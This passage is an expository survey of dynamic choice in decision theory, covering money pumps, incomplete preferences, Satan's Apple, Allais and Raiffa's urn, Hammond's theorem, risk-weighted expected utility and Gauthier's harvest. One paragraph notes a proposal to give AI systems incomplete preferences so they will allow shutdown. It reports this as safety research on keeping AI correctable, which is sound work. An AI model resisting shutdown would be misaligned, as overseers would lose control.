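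*Rational choice* similarly proposes that someone's choices are rational if, whatever series of decisions they face, they always end with something they would have picked from the full list of outcomes at the start. Suppose someone would accept one volt of pain for $2, and then another volt for another $2, but would turn down two volts for $4. These preferences form a cycle. But if they would be content with any of the three outcomes when offered all of them together, no series of choices among them can lead to one they would have rejected, so the essay treats some cyclic preferences as rational. The self-torturer would still fail this test, assuming he would never pick setting 1,000 from the full list. Alex would also fail, because he would never pick C and $97 from a list that included C and $100.

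Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012; also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) trace the man's trouble to the kind of goal he has. Avoiding extreme pain is a vague goal, in that no single step determines whether he achieves it. Writing a good book is a more familiar one. The book doesn't depend on any one moment of work, so the author would often reasonably prefer to do something else. But if she always acted on that preference, she would never write the book, and she would rather work at all of those moments than have no book.

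Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that people with vague goals have permission to do something other than what would be best at a given moment, and that they must use this permission often enough. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web must stop at some point, although one more second of surfing never does any harm. In their view, the person doesn't need to have planned when to stop, whereas Bratman thinks the self-torturer should settle on a plan and avoid changes he would later regret. The permission means the self-torturer doesn't have to go up every week, but it doesn't determine which week he should stop. A straightforward maximiser cannot use the permission, because it always takes what seems best at that moment.

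One could deny that neighbouring settings feel the same, but the differences between them may still not give the self-torturer a good reason to turn down $10,000. Gustafsson points out that someone may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two in coffee, or between two and three, but be able to tell one from three. One lump and two then differ noticeably in how they compare with three. The self-torturer can compare all the settings each week, so he could detect differences between neighbours in the same indirect way. But a difference that he can detect only by comparison doesn't make the higher setting hurt more.

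### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Incomplete preferences can also cause this kind of problem, even if they aren't cyclic. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with Kay, who has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day to the holiday doesn't make her prefer it to the course, even though she would rather have seven days at the beach than six. If she had thought the original options equally good, the extra day would have made her prefer the holiday. Philosophers say she has a preferential gap between the holiday and the course.

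The philosopher John Broome uses the story of Abraham to show how steps that each seem permissible can lead to a bad result. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that these values are too different to weigh against each other, so neither option is better and they are not equally good. It therefore seems permissible for Abraham to set out. At the foot of the mountain he reconsiders. He still has no preference between submitting to God and saving his son, so it also seems permissible to turn back. But by then he has badly damaged the trust between himself and Isaac, so turning back is definitely worse than never having set out, which he could have chosen at the start.

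Alex's preferences required him to make every trade, whereas Abraham's only allowed him to act as he did. Abraham could have avoided the bad result by staying at home or by going through with the sacrifice. Gustafsson argues that in cases like this the first choice is the mistake. Setting out could lead to something worse than staying at home but not to anything better, so a cautious agent would stay.

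Caution keeps Abraham out of trouble, but Gustafsson shows that it has a cost elsewhere. His example can be restated with Kay. Suppose that she has already booked the holiday, and that differences of up to $20 don't settle her choice between it and the course. A travel agent has four offers for her, and accepting one ends the matter:

1. Keep the holiday and pay $10.
2. Keep the holiday and pay $20.
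3. Swap the holiday for the course.
4. Swap the holiday for the course and pay $10.

If Kay refuses all four offers, she keeps the holiday without paying. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the course and $10 less, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the course, so, being cautious, she would accept it. At the second offer she would then be choosing between the course and paying $20 for the holiday, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to her paying $20 for the holiday, and could not lead to anything she prefers to paying $10 for it, so she accepts and pays $10 to keep a holiday she already had. Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational too.

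### Should options already turned down still count?

Kay could avoid paying by making it a rule never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then never pay $20 for the holiday after refusing to pay $10, or pay $10 for the course after refusing it for free. Knowing this, she could safely refuse the first offer.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal version of the rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that it likes less than another, along with any that it considers equal to one it has ruled out. It may follow any remaining plan that was not worse than an alternative open to it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another that was open to it. The proof covers sophisticated agents,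 and even naive ones as long as the probabilities of chance events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result doesn't apply to Alex, because it assumes that the agent has no cycles of strict preference.

Petersen's interest in the question comes from AI safety. Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down, and critics objected that such systems would carry out dominated plans. Petersen also considers the worry that an agent following the rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will do, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If options turn up that the agent had never thought of, the rule can narrow its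 later choices, but Petersen proves that this narrowing has a permanent limit.

Under this rule, once Abraham reaches the foot of the mountain, he must go on and sacrifice Isaac, because turning back is worse than staying at home, which he turned down. Someone who faced the same choice but never had the chance to stay at home would be free to turn back.

This difference violates separability, the principle that an agent should choose at a point inside a tree as if the rest of the tree had never existed. Gustafsson defends the principle on the grounds that losing the option to stay at home is a sunk cost, like money already spent. Once Abraham has reached the mountain, that loss gives him no reason to prefer the sacrifice. Petersen emphasises that the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Abraham has no preference between going on and turning back, so the rule only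 restricts him to one of two options he was willing to take.

An agent that follows the rule is therefore not quite a straightforward maximiser. It never takes an option when it prefers another that is still available, but it uses the past to choose between options even when nothing about the future depends on the past. Resolute choice departs much further from straightforward maximising, since it can require an agent to do something it would rather not.

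### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle in which the agent's preferences are neither cyclic nor incomplete. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. There is no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

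Satan advises her to think about one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, and taking piece 1 still gives her more apple. So she does better to take piece 1, whatever she does with the rest. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

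Suppose piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, and staying in the Garden is worth 10. Taking the first n pieces and then stopping is worth 11 − 1/2ⁿ, which gets closer to 11 with every extra piece. But taking all the pieces is worth only 1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats this sudden drop at infinity as the source of a family of puzzles.

If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues say she can ignore Satan's argument. The argument seems convincing because similar ones work when there are finitely many options. If a wardrobe is finite and the green trousers look better than any other pair whatever else is worn, then the best outfit must include them. But Eve has no best option, because whatever finite number of pieces she chooses, one more would be better. The most anyone can tell her is to take a very large finite number.

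The problem is worse if she has to decide about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. With finitely many pieces, she could reason back from the end. If there were 100 pieces and she had to leave for taking more than 60, she would refuse the piece that brought her total to 61. With infinitely many pieces, there is no last one to reason back from, and no single piece takes her over the limit, because she has taken only finitely many so far and one more keeps the number finite.

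Following the backward equations from the finite case now leads to a bad result. Suppose Eve values each point in the tree at the highest amount she can get arbitrarily close to from there. At the start this is 11. Taking a piece leaves the value unchanged, and refusing one lowers it by the size of the piece, so taking is always the highest-valued option. In a finite tree, always choosing the highest-valued option would get her the starting value. Here no plan is worth 11, and choosing this way gets her 1. Bellman had this danger in mind when he warned that an endless process may have no maximum.

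Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve's best course depends on how her choices affect one another. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she believes that taking piece 1 will lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it will lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that no choice influences any later one, she is rationally required to take the piece at every step. Deciding in advance to stop at a million doesn't help, because when she gets there, taking the next piece will still be better than refusing it.

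Arntzenius and colleagues make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite series of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so should tell her to take piece 37. Every other adviser should do the same for their own piece, and together they get her thrown out. Arntzenius and colleagues also note that any commitment would have to be extremely reliable. If Eve had even an independent one in ten million chance of giving in at each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

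Gustafsson discusses a similar case in which an agent receives more money with every trade it accepts, but has to give it all back and pay extra if it accepts infinitely many. Refusing any trade ends the series and lets the agent keep its gains so far. He argues that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every trade, because if it expected to accept all the later ones, it would do better to refuse the first. He finds it harder to say where the agent should stop, and tentatively suggests that it should not trade at all, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. His argument doesn't apply to Eve, because refusing a piece doesn't end her series. If she expects to take all the later pieces, refusing piece 1 only means she leaves the Garden with less apple.

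Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". This verdict rests on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* also compares agents in these infinite cases with Alex. They too are open to a money pump, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. If so, being open to a money pump isn't enough to show that Alex's preferences are irrational.

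## Why do attitudes to risk make some maximisers abandon their plans?

An agent can abandon its plan even when its ranking of outcomes never changes and has no cycles or gaps, and the tree is short. The backward proof assumed that the agent values gambles by expected utility. Many people's choices don't fit that assumption, and the best-known example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

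### The Allais choices

Someone will draw one ticket at random from 100. A person chooses between A and B, and then, as a separate problem, between C and D.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A and D. With A they are certain to be rich, and even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too high. With either C or D they will probably get nothing, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning (10% instead of 11%) for a prize five times as large. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, finds this combination reasonable at first sight.

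But no expected-utility maximiser could choose this way. If u is the person's utility function, preferring A to B means

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

Preferring D to C means

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

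The two results contradict each other, however much or little the person values the extra $4 million.

The pattern violates independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles survives mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Then for any L, M and N, and any p above 0, independence requires that

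L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N

In the Allais case, if one of the eleven tickets from 90 to 100 is drawn, A and C give a sure $1 million, while B and D give a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A and B each combine one of these prospects with an 89% chance of $1 million, and C and D each combine one with an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, someone who prefers A to B must prefer the sure million to the 10/11 gamble, and so must also prefer C to D.

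One defence of choosing A and D is that the table leaves out how the outcomes feel. Getting nothing from B may hurt more than getting nothing from D, because someone who chose B could have had a certain million. If they care about that, the two outcomes differ, and they may be maximising expected utility after all. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built theories of regret and disappointment on this idea. But Thoma argues that we can imagine someone who cares only about money and still chooses A and D, and the harder questions are about this person, whom she calls Rory.

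The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, had these preferences himself but came to think they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, retells Savage's explanation. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small next to the price of the car. But he realises that if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. He pays for the car with or without the radio, just as the first 89 tickets pay the same under either option, so neither should affect the decision.

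### Raiffa's urn

Lotito describes how, in 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais problem into a sequence of events. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 Rory announces what he will choose if he draws a white ball, and at 9.00 he draws a ball. If it is orange, he wins a fixed prize, Q. If it is white, then at 9.05 he chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

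Raiffa asked whether, if the ball is white, Rory's choice should depend on what Q would have been, and whether his announcement at 8.55 should differ from his choice at 9.05. Anyone who answers no to both, as seems natural, cannot have the Allais pattern. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing C when Q is nothing and A when Q is $1 million. Planning to gamble amounts to choosing D when Q is nothing and B when Q is $1 million.

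Suppose that Rory would take the sure million if he faced only the choice between it and the gamble.

| Prize for an orange ball | Rory's plan at 8.55 | What he does at 9.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gamble, because he prefers D to C | Takes the million |
| $1 million | Take the million, because he prefers A to B | Takes the million |

He abandons his plan when Q is nothing. If he preferred the gamble to the sure million, he would keep that plan but abandon the one he made for the other version of the urn. So whichever he prefers, he will abandon his plan in one of the two versions. Thoma adds that if he has no preference, adding a small bonus to one option will give him one.

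Rory's tastes don't change between 8.55 and 9.05. He always prefers more money to less, and he knew from the start that he might draw a white ball. Even at 9.05, he would pick D over C if someone offered him the original lotteries. But he no longer faces those lotteries, because the 89% chance of an orange ball has gone.

The backward proof fails here because, for Rory, replacing the gamble with the sure million improves the white branch when he considers that branch alone, but makes the whole prospect worse.

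Foresight doesn't help Rory in this tree. A sophisticated Rory knows at 8.55 that he will take the million, but he has no earlier choice that could prevent it. Like a naive Rory, he ends up with C, although he prefers D.

### Losing a dollar for certain

Plan C is not dominated, since it pays a million in the case where the gamble would have lost. Rory could therefore say that he has only swapped one reasonable risk for another. Adding small payments removes this excuse, though a naive Rory and a sophisticated Rory need different offers.

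Suppose Q is nothing and that, before the draw, someone offers Rory a settlement of $1,000,001 if the ball is white and $1 if it is orange. This is C plus a dollar, and we can assume the extra dollar is too little to make him prefer the settlement to D. A naive Rory turns it down because he plans to gamble. But if he draws a white ball, he takes the million instead. He ends up a dollar worse off than if he had settled, whichever ball he draws. A sophisticated Rory foresees this and accepts the settlement. Lotito works through a tree of this kind, designed by McClennen (1990), with prizes of about $2,400.

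In another version of the case, a contract that costs a dollar and commits Rory to the gamble replaces the settlement. A naive Rory sees no need for the contract. A sophisticated Rory expects to end up with C if he doesn't sign, and he prefers D minus a dollar to C, so he pays.

| Plan | Orange ball (89 in 100) | White ball, gamble wins (10 in 100) | White ball, gamble loses (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
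| Pay to commit to the gamble | −$1 | $4,999,999 | −$1 |
| Pay nothing, then gamble | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

Rory has carried out a dominated plan, because he could have gambled without paying. Thoma, who uses this example, notes that a sophisticated Rory would also pay to avoid learning the colour of the ball. Without knowing the colour, he would be choosing between C and D, and could have D. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money would never pay to avoid information it could ignore.

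The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has replied that the cheaper plan isn't available to a sophisticated Rory, because he would not carry it out. Thoma, McClennen and the philosopher Katie Steele reject this because nothing outside Rory stops him from gambling at 9.05. If the reply worked, it would also excuse Alex, because he could have kept his computer for free only by refusing a trade that he would have accepted.

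### Hammond's theorem

Raiffa's urn catches one pattern of preference. In 1988 Hammond proved a general result about rules for choosing in decision trees. Such a rule marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point. His theorem has three premises:

1. Behaviour depends only on consequences. If two trees make the same set of prospects available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same prospects in both, however differently the trees are laid out.
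2. Behaviour continues unchanged in subtrees. At any point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the tree began there.
3. The rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the consequences in question.

It follows that the agent chooses as if from a complete and transitive ranking of prospects that satisfies independence. Hammond adds that one further premise, continuity, is needed to derive expected utility. Continuity rules out, for example, an agent that cares about one thing so much that no chance of anything else could outweigh the slightest risk to it.

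Comparing two trees shows why independence follows. In the first, chance leads with probability p to a choice between L and M, and otherwise to N. By the second premise, an agent that prefers L to M will take L when it gets there, so its prospect from the start is pL + (1 − p)N. In the second tree, the agent makes a single choice at the start between pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. Both trees make the same two prospects available, so by the first premise the agent must end up with the same one in both. It must therefore prefer pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N whenever it prefers L to M, which is what independence requires. The third premise ensures that the rule applies to both trees, whatever L, M, N and p are.

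Rory fails this comparison because he gets C in one tree and D in the other. The first tree is the urn with no prize for an orange ball, and the second is the direct choice between C and D.

The third premise is demanding because it lets trees an agent will never meet count against its preferences, as they did in Gustafsson's case against Alex. Completeness also comes partly from the set-up. Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." But Kay had no preference between a beach holiday and a painting course and could still pick one, so having to choose doesn't show that she has ranked them.

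Hammond's 2022 paper restates the result in terms of regret. He calls a consequence predictably regrettable if it results from a mistake the agent could have recognised in advance, so losing a fair bet that was worth taking doesn't count. In any set of available prospects, some may be regrettable, but never all of them. Hammond calls an agent's preferences between pairs of prospects "prerational" if some way of behaving would avoid regrettable consequences in every finite tree and in every subtree. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of independence for events that have no given probabilities.

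In the urn case, this means that Rory can't avoid regret if the ball is white. C is regrettable when judged over the whole tree, because he could have had D, and the gamble is regrettable when judged from 9.05, because he could have had a sure million. But this gives him a new reason to change his preferences only if he accepts that both judgements apply to the same choice. Someone who thinks that the choice at 9.05 is still between C and D will say that he has nothing to regret if he gambles.

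### Can a risk that is over still matter?

The economist Mark Machina (1989) and McClennen both take that view. They reject separability, and so deny that Rory must choose at 9.05 as if the draw had never taken place. For Machina, a risk that the agent has run without its coming true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. At 9.05 Rory has already borne an 89% risk of getting nothing. Machina would have him keep that risk in the calculation, so that he compares

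- an 89% chance of nothing, already borne, with an 11% chance of a sure million
- an 89% chance of nothing, already borne, with an 11% chance of the gamble.

These are C and D again. Rory prefers D, so he gambles, as he planned.

Machina's own example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. The daughter wins the toss. The son then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she chose as though the decision tree began at that moment, she would agree, and would have the same reason to toss again after every result. She refuses because her son has already had his chance to win the treat.

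The mother's refusal is clearly reasonable, but it may not help defend Rory. She cares about fairness, so a treat that follows a fair toss is a different outcome for her from one that doesn't. We could account for her refusal by describing her outcomes more fully, without giving up separability. But Rory cares only about money, and the orange balls he didn't draw make no difference to how much he will have. Machina therefore has to argue that a reasonable attitude to risk can depend on the whole gamble, including outcomes that can no longer happen.

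McClennen separates the principles that are in play. Lotito sets out four of them:

- **Simple reduction.** When a single choice at the start settles everything, the agent ranks plans only by the chances they give of each outcome.
- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.** It makes no difference whether the agent settles its whole plan with one choice at the start or makes each choice when it comes.
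- **Dynamic consistency.** The plan the agent judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at each later choice point it reaches.
- **Separability.** The agent chooses at each point as it would if the tree began there.

An agent that satisfies all four must also satisfy independence, so anyone with Rory's preferences has to give up at least one.

| Agent | Principle it gives up | What it does when an orange ball pays nothing |
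|---|---|---|
| Naive Rory | Dynamic consistency | Plans to gamble, then takes the million |
| Sophisticated Rory | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | Expects to take the million, and does |
| Resolute Rory | Separability | Plans to gamble, and does |
| Expected-utility maximiser | None | Has the same preference before and after the draw |

Hammond keeps all four principles and rejects Rory's preferences, while Machina and McClennen keep the preferences and drop separability. They also object to the sophisticated compromise. Lotito points out that a sophisticated Rory behaves like an expected-utility maximiser in the urn problem, but shows the Allais pattern when he makes a single choice at the start. His behaviour therefore depends on the layout of the decision tree, even when the available prospects are the same.

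The theorem doesn't settle which principle to drop. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates it as a conditional. If an agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, satisfies separability, and multiplies probabilities in the ordinary way, then it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. She notes that one can read this as a case for independence or as a reason to reject one of the other conditions.

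An agent could even stop treating an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance as the same as a 10% chance. According to Etchart-Vincent, people often fail to treat such gambles alike, and theories that allow this escape the usual objections. But these theories make calculations in decision trees difficult, and few theorists have developed them.

Thoma thinks that Hammond's premises are attractive only because we switch between two standards. We could judge Rory's choice at 9.05 by his preferences among the prospects still open to him. By that standard he should take the million, and it doesn't matter that this departs from his plan. Or we could judge it by his preferences, which haven't changed, among the prospects he had at the start. By that standard he should gamble, and it doesn't matter that he would choose differently in a fresh tree. Each standard supports one of the premises and gives no reason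 to accept the other. If she is right, the theorem shows that Rory can't satisfy both premises, but it gives no reason why he should want to.

The dollar contract is harder to dismiss because it relies only on the fact that Rory wants money and ends up with less of it whatever happens, not on either set of preferences among prospects. Thoma accepts that this makes his course of action irrational, but argues that he need not give up his Allais preferences, because he could also avoid the loss by being resolute.

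### Risk-weighted expected utility

Most alternatives to expected utility began as descriptions of how people choose, but the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility in 2013 as a theory of how they may rationally choose. Suppose someone has to decide whether to give up 40 muffins for a 50% chance of getting 100. Even if they value every muffin equally, it isn't obvious that wanting muffins commits them to one answer. Buchak holds that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes.

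For a gamble with three possible outcomes, her formula is

u(worst) + r(p) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(q) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the middle outcome and q is the probability of the best one. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it. If r(p) is simply p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is p², the agent is cautious, and counts an improvement with an even chance at only a quarter of its value.

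The cautious version produces the Allais pattern. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Prospect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C. But once it has drawn a white ball, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so at 9.05 it prefers the gamble, unlike Rory. It therefore keeps its plan when an orange ball pays nothing. When an orange ball pays $1 million, it abandons its plan to take the sure million and gambles instead.

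In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), R. A. Briggs argued against Buchak that risk-weighted preferences can lead an agent to a dominated strategy when it chooses in sequence. Briggs also argued that the agent loses a valuable way of simplifying its decisions. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore tickets that give the same prize whichever option it chooses, but an agent that follows Buchak's formula must consider them. Buchak replied the same year that neither argument shows such agents to be irrational, but she granted that the criticisms had revealed some disadvantages of her theory.

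Being resolute would protect the agent from the dominated strategy, but it makes the loss of simplicity worse, because a resolute agent has to consider the risks it has already run as well as those still to come. Thoma argues that this creates a deeper problem, which she introduces with a conversation Paul Samuelson reported in 1963. Samuelson offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson showed that this is inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series.

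Buchak's theory can explain the colleague's choices. Suppose that he values each dollar equally and that r(p) is p². A single bet is then worth −100 + ¼ × 300, or −$25, to him, so he refuses it. A hundred bets, taken as one gamble, are worth about $4,150 to him, compared with an expected value of $5,000. He values ten thousand bets at about 98% of their expected value. The more independent risks he considers together, the more predictable the total becomes and the less his caution matters.

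But a person's life contains many risks. Thoma argues that an agent that is resolute, and includes everything relevant when it frames a decision, should treat each risk as part of one much larger gamble that combines them all. It will then behave approximately like an expected-utility maximiser, and will no longer make the choices that Buchak's theory was meant to permit. The agent can avoid this by considering its decisions in smaller groups or by being less than fully resolute. Thoma sees nothing irrational in either, but the theory's predictions then depend heavily on how the agent happens to group its decisions.

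Defenders of the Allais pattern need resolute choice to escape the dominated plan, but an agent that is resolute over its whole life may show little of the pattern. How much remains depends on the risks. Less of it remains when the agent faces many small, independent bets, because these largely cancel out. More could remain when the agent has a chance of $5 million, which could matter far more than everything else in its life.

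### Unknown probabilities

The same difficulty affects agents that dislike ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know.

Now suppose someone draws a ball and says whether it is yellow, and the person bets on red or black only if it isn't. The person plans to bet on black if a yellow ball wins the prize, and on red if a yellow ball wins nothing. Once they know the ball isn't yellow, they face the same choice in both cases, so if they follow separability, they will abandon one of the plans. Hammond's 2022 theorem rules out these preferences along with Rory's.

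### What do people do?

Experiments on this question often use the common ratio problem, a simpler relative of the Allais choices. In a version from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the typical person prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Multiplying both chances in the first pair by 34% gives the second pair, so this pattern also violates independence.

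Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, gave different groups different versions of such a problem. By comparing versions that differed in one respect, they could test the principles behind independence separately. The principle they called timing independence failed, because people chose differently depending on whether they had to commit before the first chance event or could choose after it. The experiment found less evidence against separability, which suggests that the participants did not let past risks affect their later choices as Machina recommends. Lotito notes that the experimenters interpreted some of their results as sophisticated choice, in which people used the early commitment to control what they would do later.

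Comparing groups can't show how any one person deals with the conflict, so Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected both decisions and valuations from the same people. They classified most as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic Decision Making*, used a different design and classified most people as resolute, a sizeable minority as sophisticated, and few as naive.

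The two studies agree that a substantial share of people behave resolutely, but disagree on how common the other types are. The types are hard to measure partly because an experimenter has to infer both a person's attitude to risk and how they handle plans from the same choices. The method also can't classify anyone who maximises expected utility, because such a person would carry out the same plan whether naive, sophisticated or resolute.

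## How can being predictable cost a maximiser the best outcome?

The backward proof also assumed that nothing earlier in the tree depends on what anyone expects the agent to do later. If other people act on their predictions of what the agent will do, it can end up with an outcome that it ranks below another one before, during and after its choices, even if it has orderly preferences and perfect foresight.

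### The harvest

Gauthier adapted his standard example from the philosopher David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready to harvest next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than by working alone. The neighbour has to decide first, and he will help only if he expects the farmer to help him in return.

Gauthier gives no numbers, but these fit his description:

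| What happens | Worth to the farmer | Worth to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour helps and the farmer doesn't | 10 | 2 |
| Both help | 8 | 8 |
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 5 |

We can reason back from the end. Suppose the neighbour has helped and the neighbour's crops are now ready. The farmer already has his harvest in, so he gets 8 if he helps and 10 if he stays at home, and he stays at home. The neighbour can work this out in advance. He would get 2 by helping and 5 by not helping, so he doesn't help. The farmer harvests alone and gets 5, although he never preferred 5 to 8.

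Gauthier excludes the usual reasons for returning a favour. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he doesn't care about next year's help or his reputation. He is also indifferent to his neighbour. He can't get the 10 by lying, because he is a poor deceiver and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Both men are rational, and each knows the other is.

The problem requires only that the two men want different things, so the farmer needn't be selfish. If both simply wanted the world to go as well as possible, and knew the same facts, they would rank the outcomes the same way.

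Helping lowers the farmer's payoff by 2, so any incentive to help worth more than 2 would solve the problem. For example, he could precommit by leaving a deposit worth 3 with a lawyer, to be forfeited if he didn't help. Staying at home would then bring him 7 and helping would bring him 8, so he would prefer to help. If the lawyer charged a fee worth 1, the farmer would end up with 7 instead of 8. Gauthier expects that such arrangements will almost always cost more than a sincere assurance would, if the farmer could give one.

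A little algebra shows where the backward proof fails. Let p be the probability that the neighbour helps. A farmer who would return the help can expect

8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p

and a farmer who wouldn't can expect

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

The probability p depends on what the neighbour thinks the farmer will do. If it were fixed, not returning the help would be at least as good whatever p was. Suppose p is r for a farmer who would return the help and k for one who wouldn't. Their average payoffs are then 5 + 3r and 5 + 5k, so the farmer who would return the help does better whenever k is less than 0.6r. This can happen even if the neighbour sometimes misjudges farmers. If he always helped those who would repay him, and was fooled by half of those who wouldn't, the first group would get 8 on average and the second 7.5.

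Being easy to read therefore hurts only some agents. It lowers k, which hurts a farmer who would accept help and give nothing back, but it also raises r, which benefits a farmer who would repay the help.

### Was the better outcome open to the farmer?

One could object that the farmer did as well as a rational person in his position can. Someone who cared about keeping their word or was fond of the neighbour would have got 8, but the farmer has neither motive. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do the way a lack of strength or acting talent does. When the neighbour's crops are ready, nothing prevents the farmer from helping. A rational person chooses among the actions open to them according to their reasons, and the actions they reject were still open. Thoma and others said much the same about Rory, who could have gambled without paying for a contract.

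But Gauthier makes his reply less decisive by adding that whether an action is rational can affect whether the agent can do something else, even though it doesn't affect whether the agent can do that action. To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must intend to keep it and believe that he will. If he thinks he will have most reason to stay at home, and knows that he acts on his reasons, he must expect to stay at home. So he can't sincerely say that he will return the help, even though he is able to, and the neighbour won't come without a sincere assurance.

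Gauthier argues that the farmer couldn't make his assurance sincere by weighing his reasons differently at different times. Suppose that this week he gave most weight to the fact that helping each other is the best course he can choose, and that once he had been helped, he gave most weight to the burden of helping. He would already know this week how he was going to weigh his reasons later, so his assurance would be insincere.

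For the same reason, the farmer can't plan to get 10. He might give a sincere assurance and later change his mind, but he can't plan to do both. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is mistaken about his reasons, but this is true only if returning the help would be rational after he has received it.

### The toxin puzzle

The problem can also arise without the neighbour. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers her a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will detect whether she has the intention. If it does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink.

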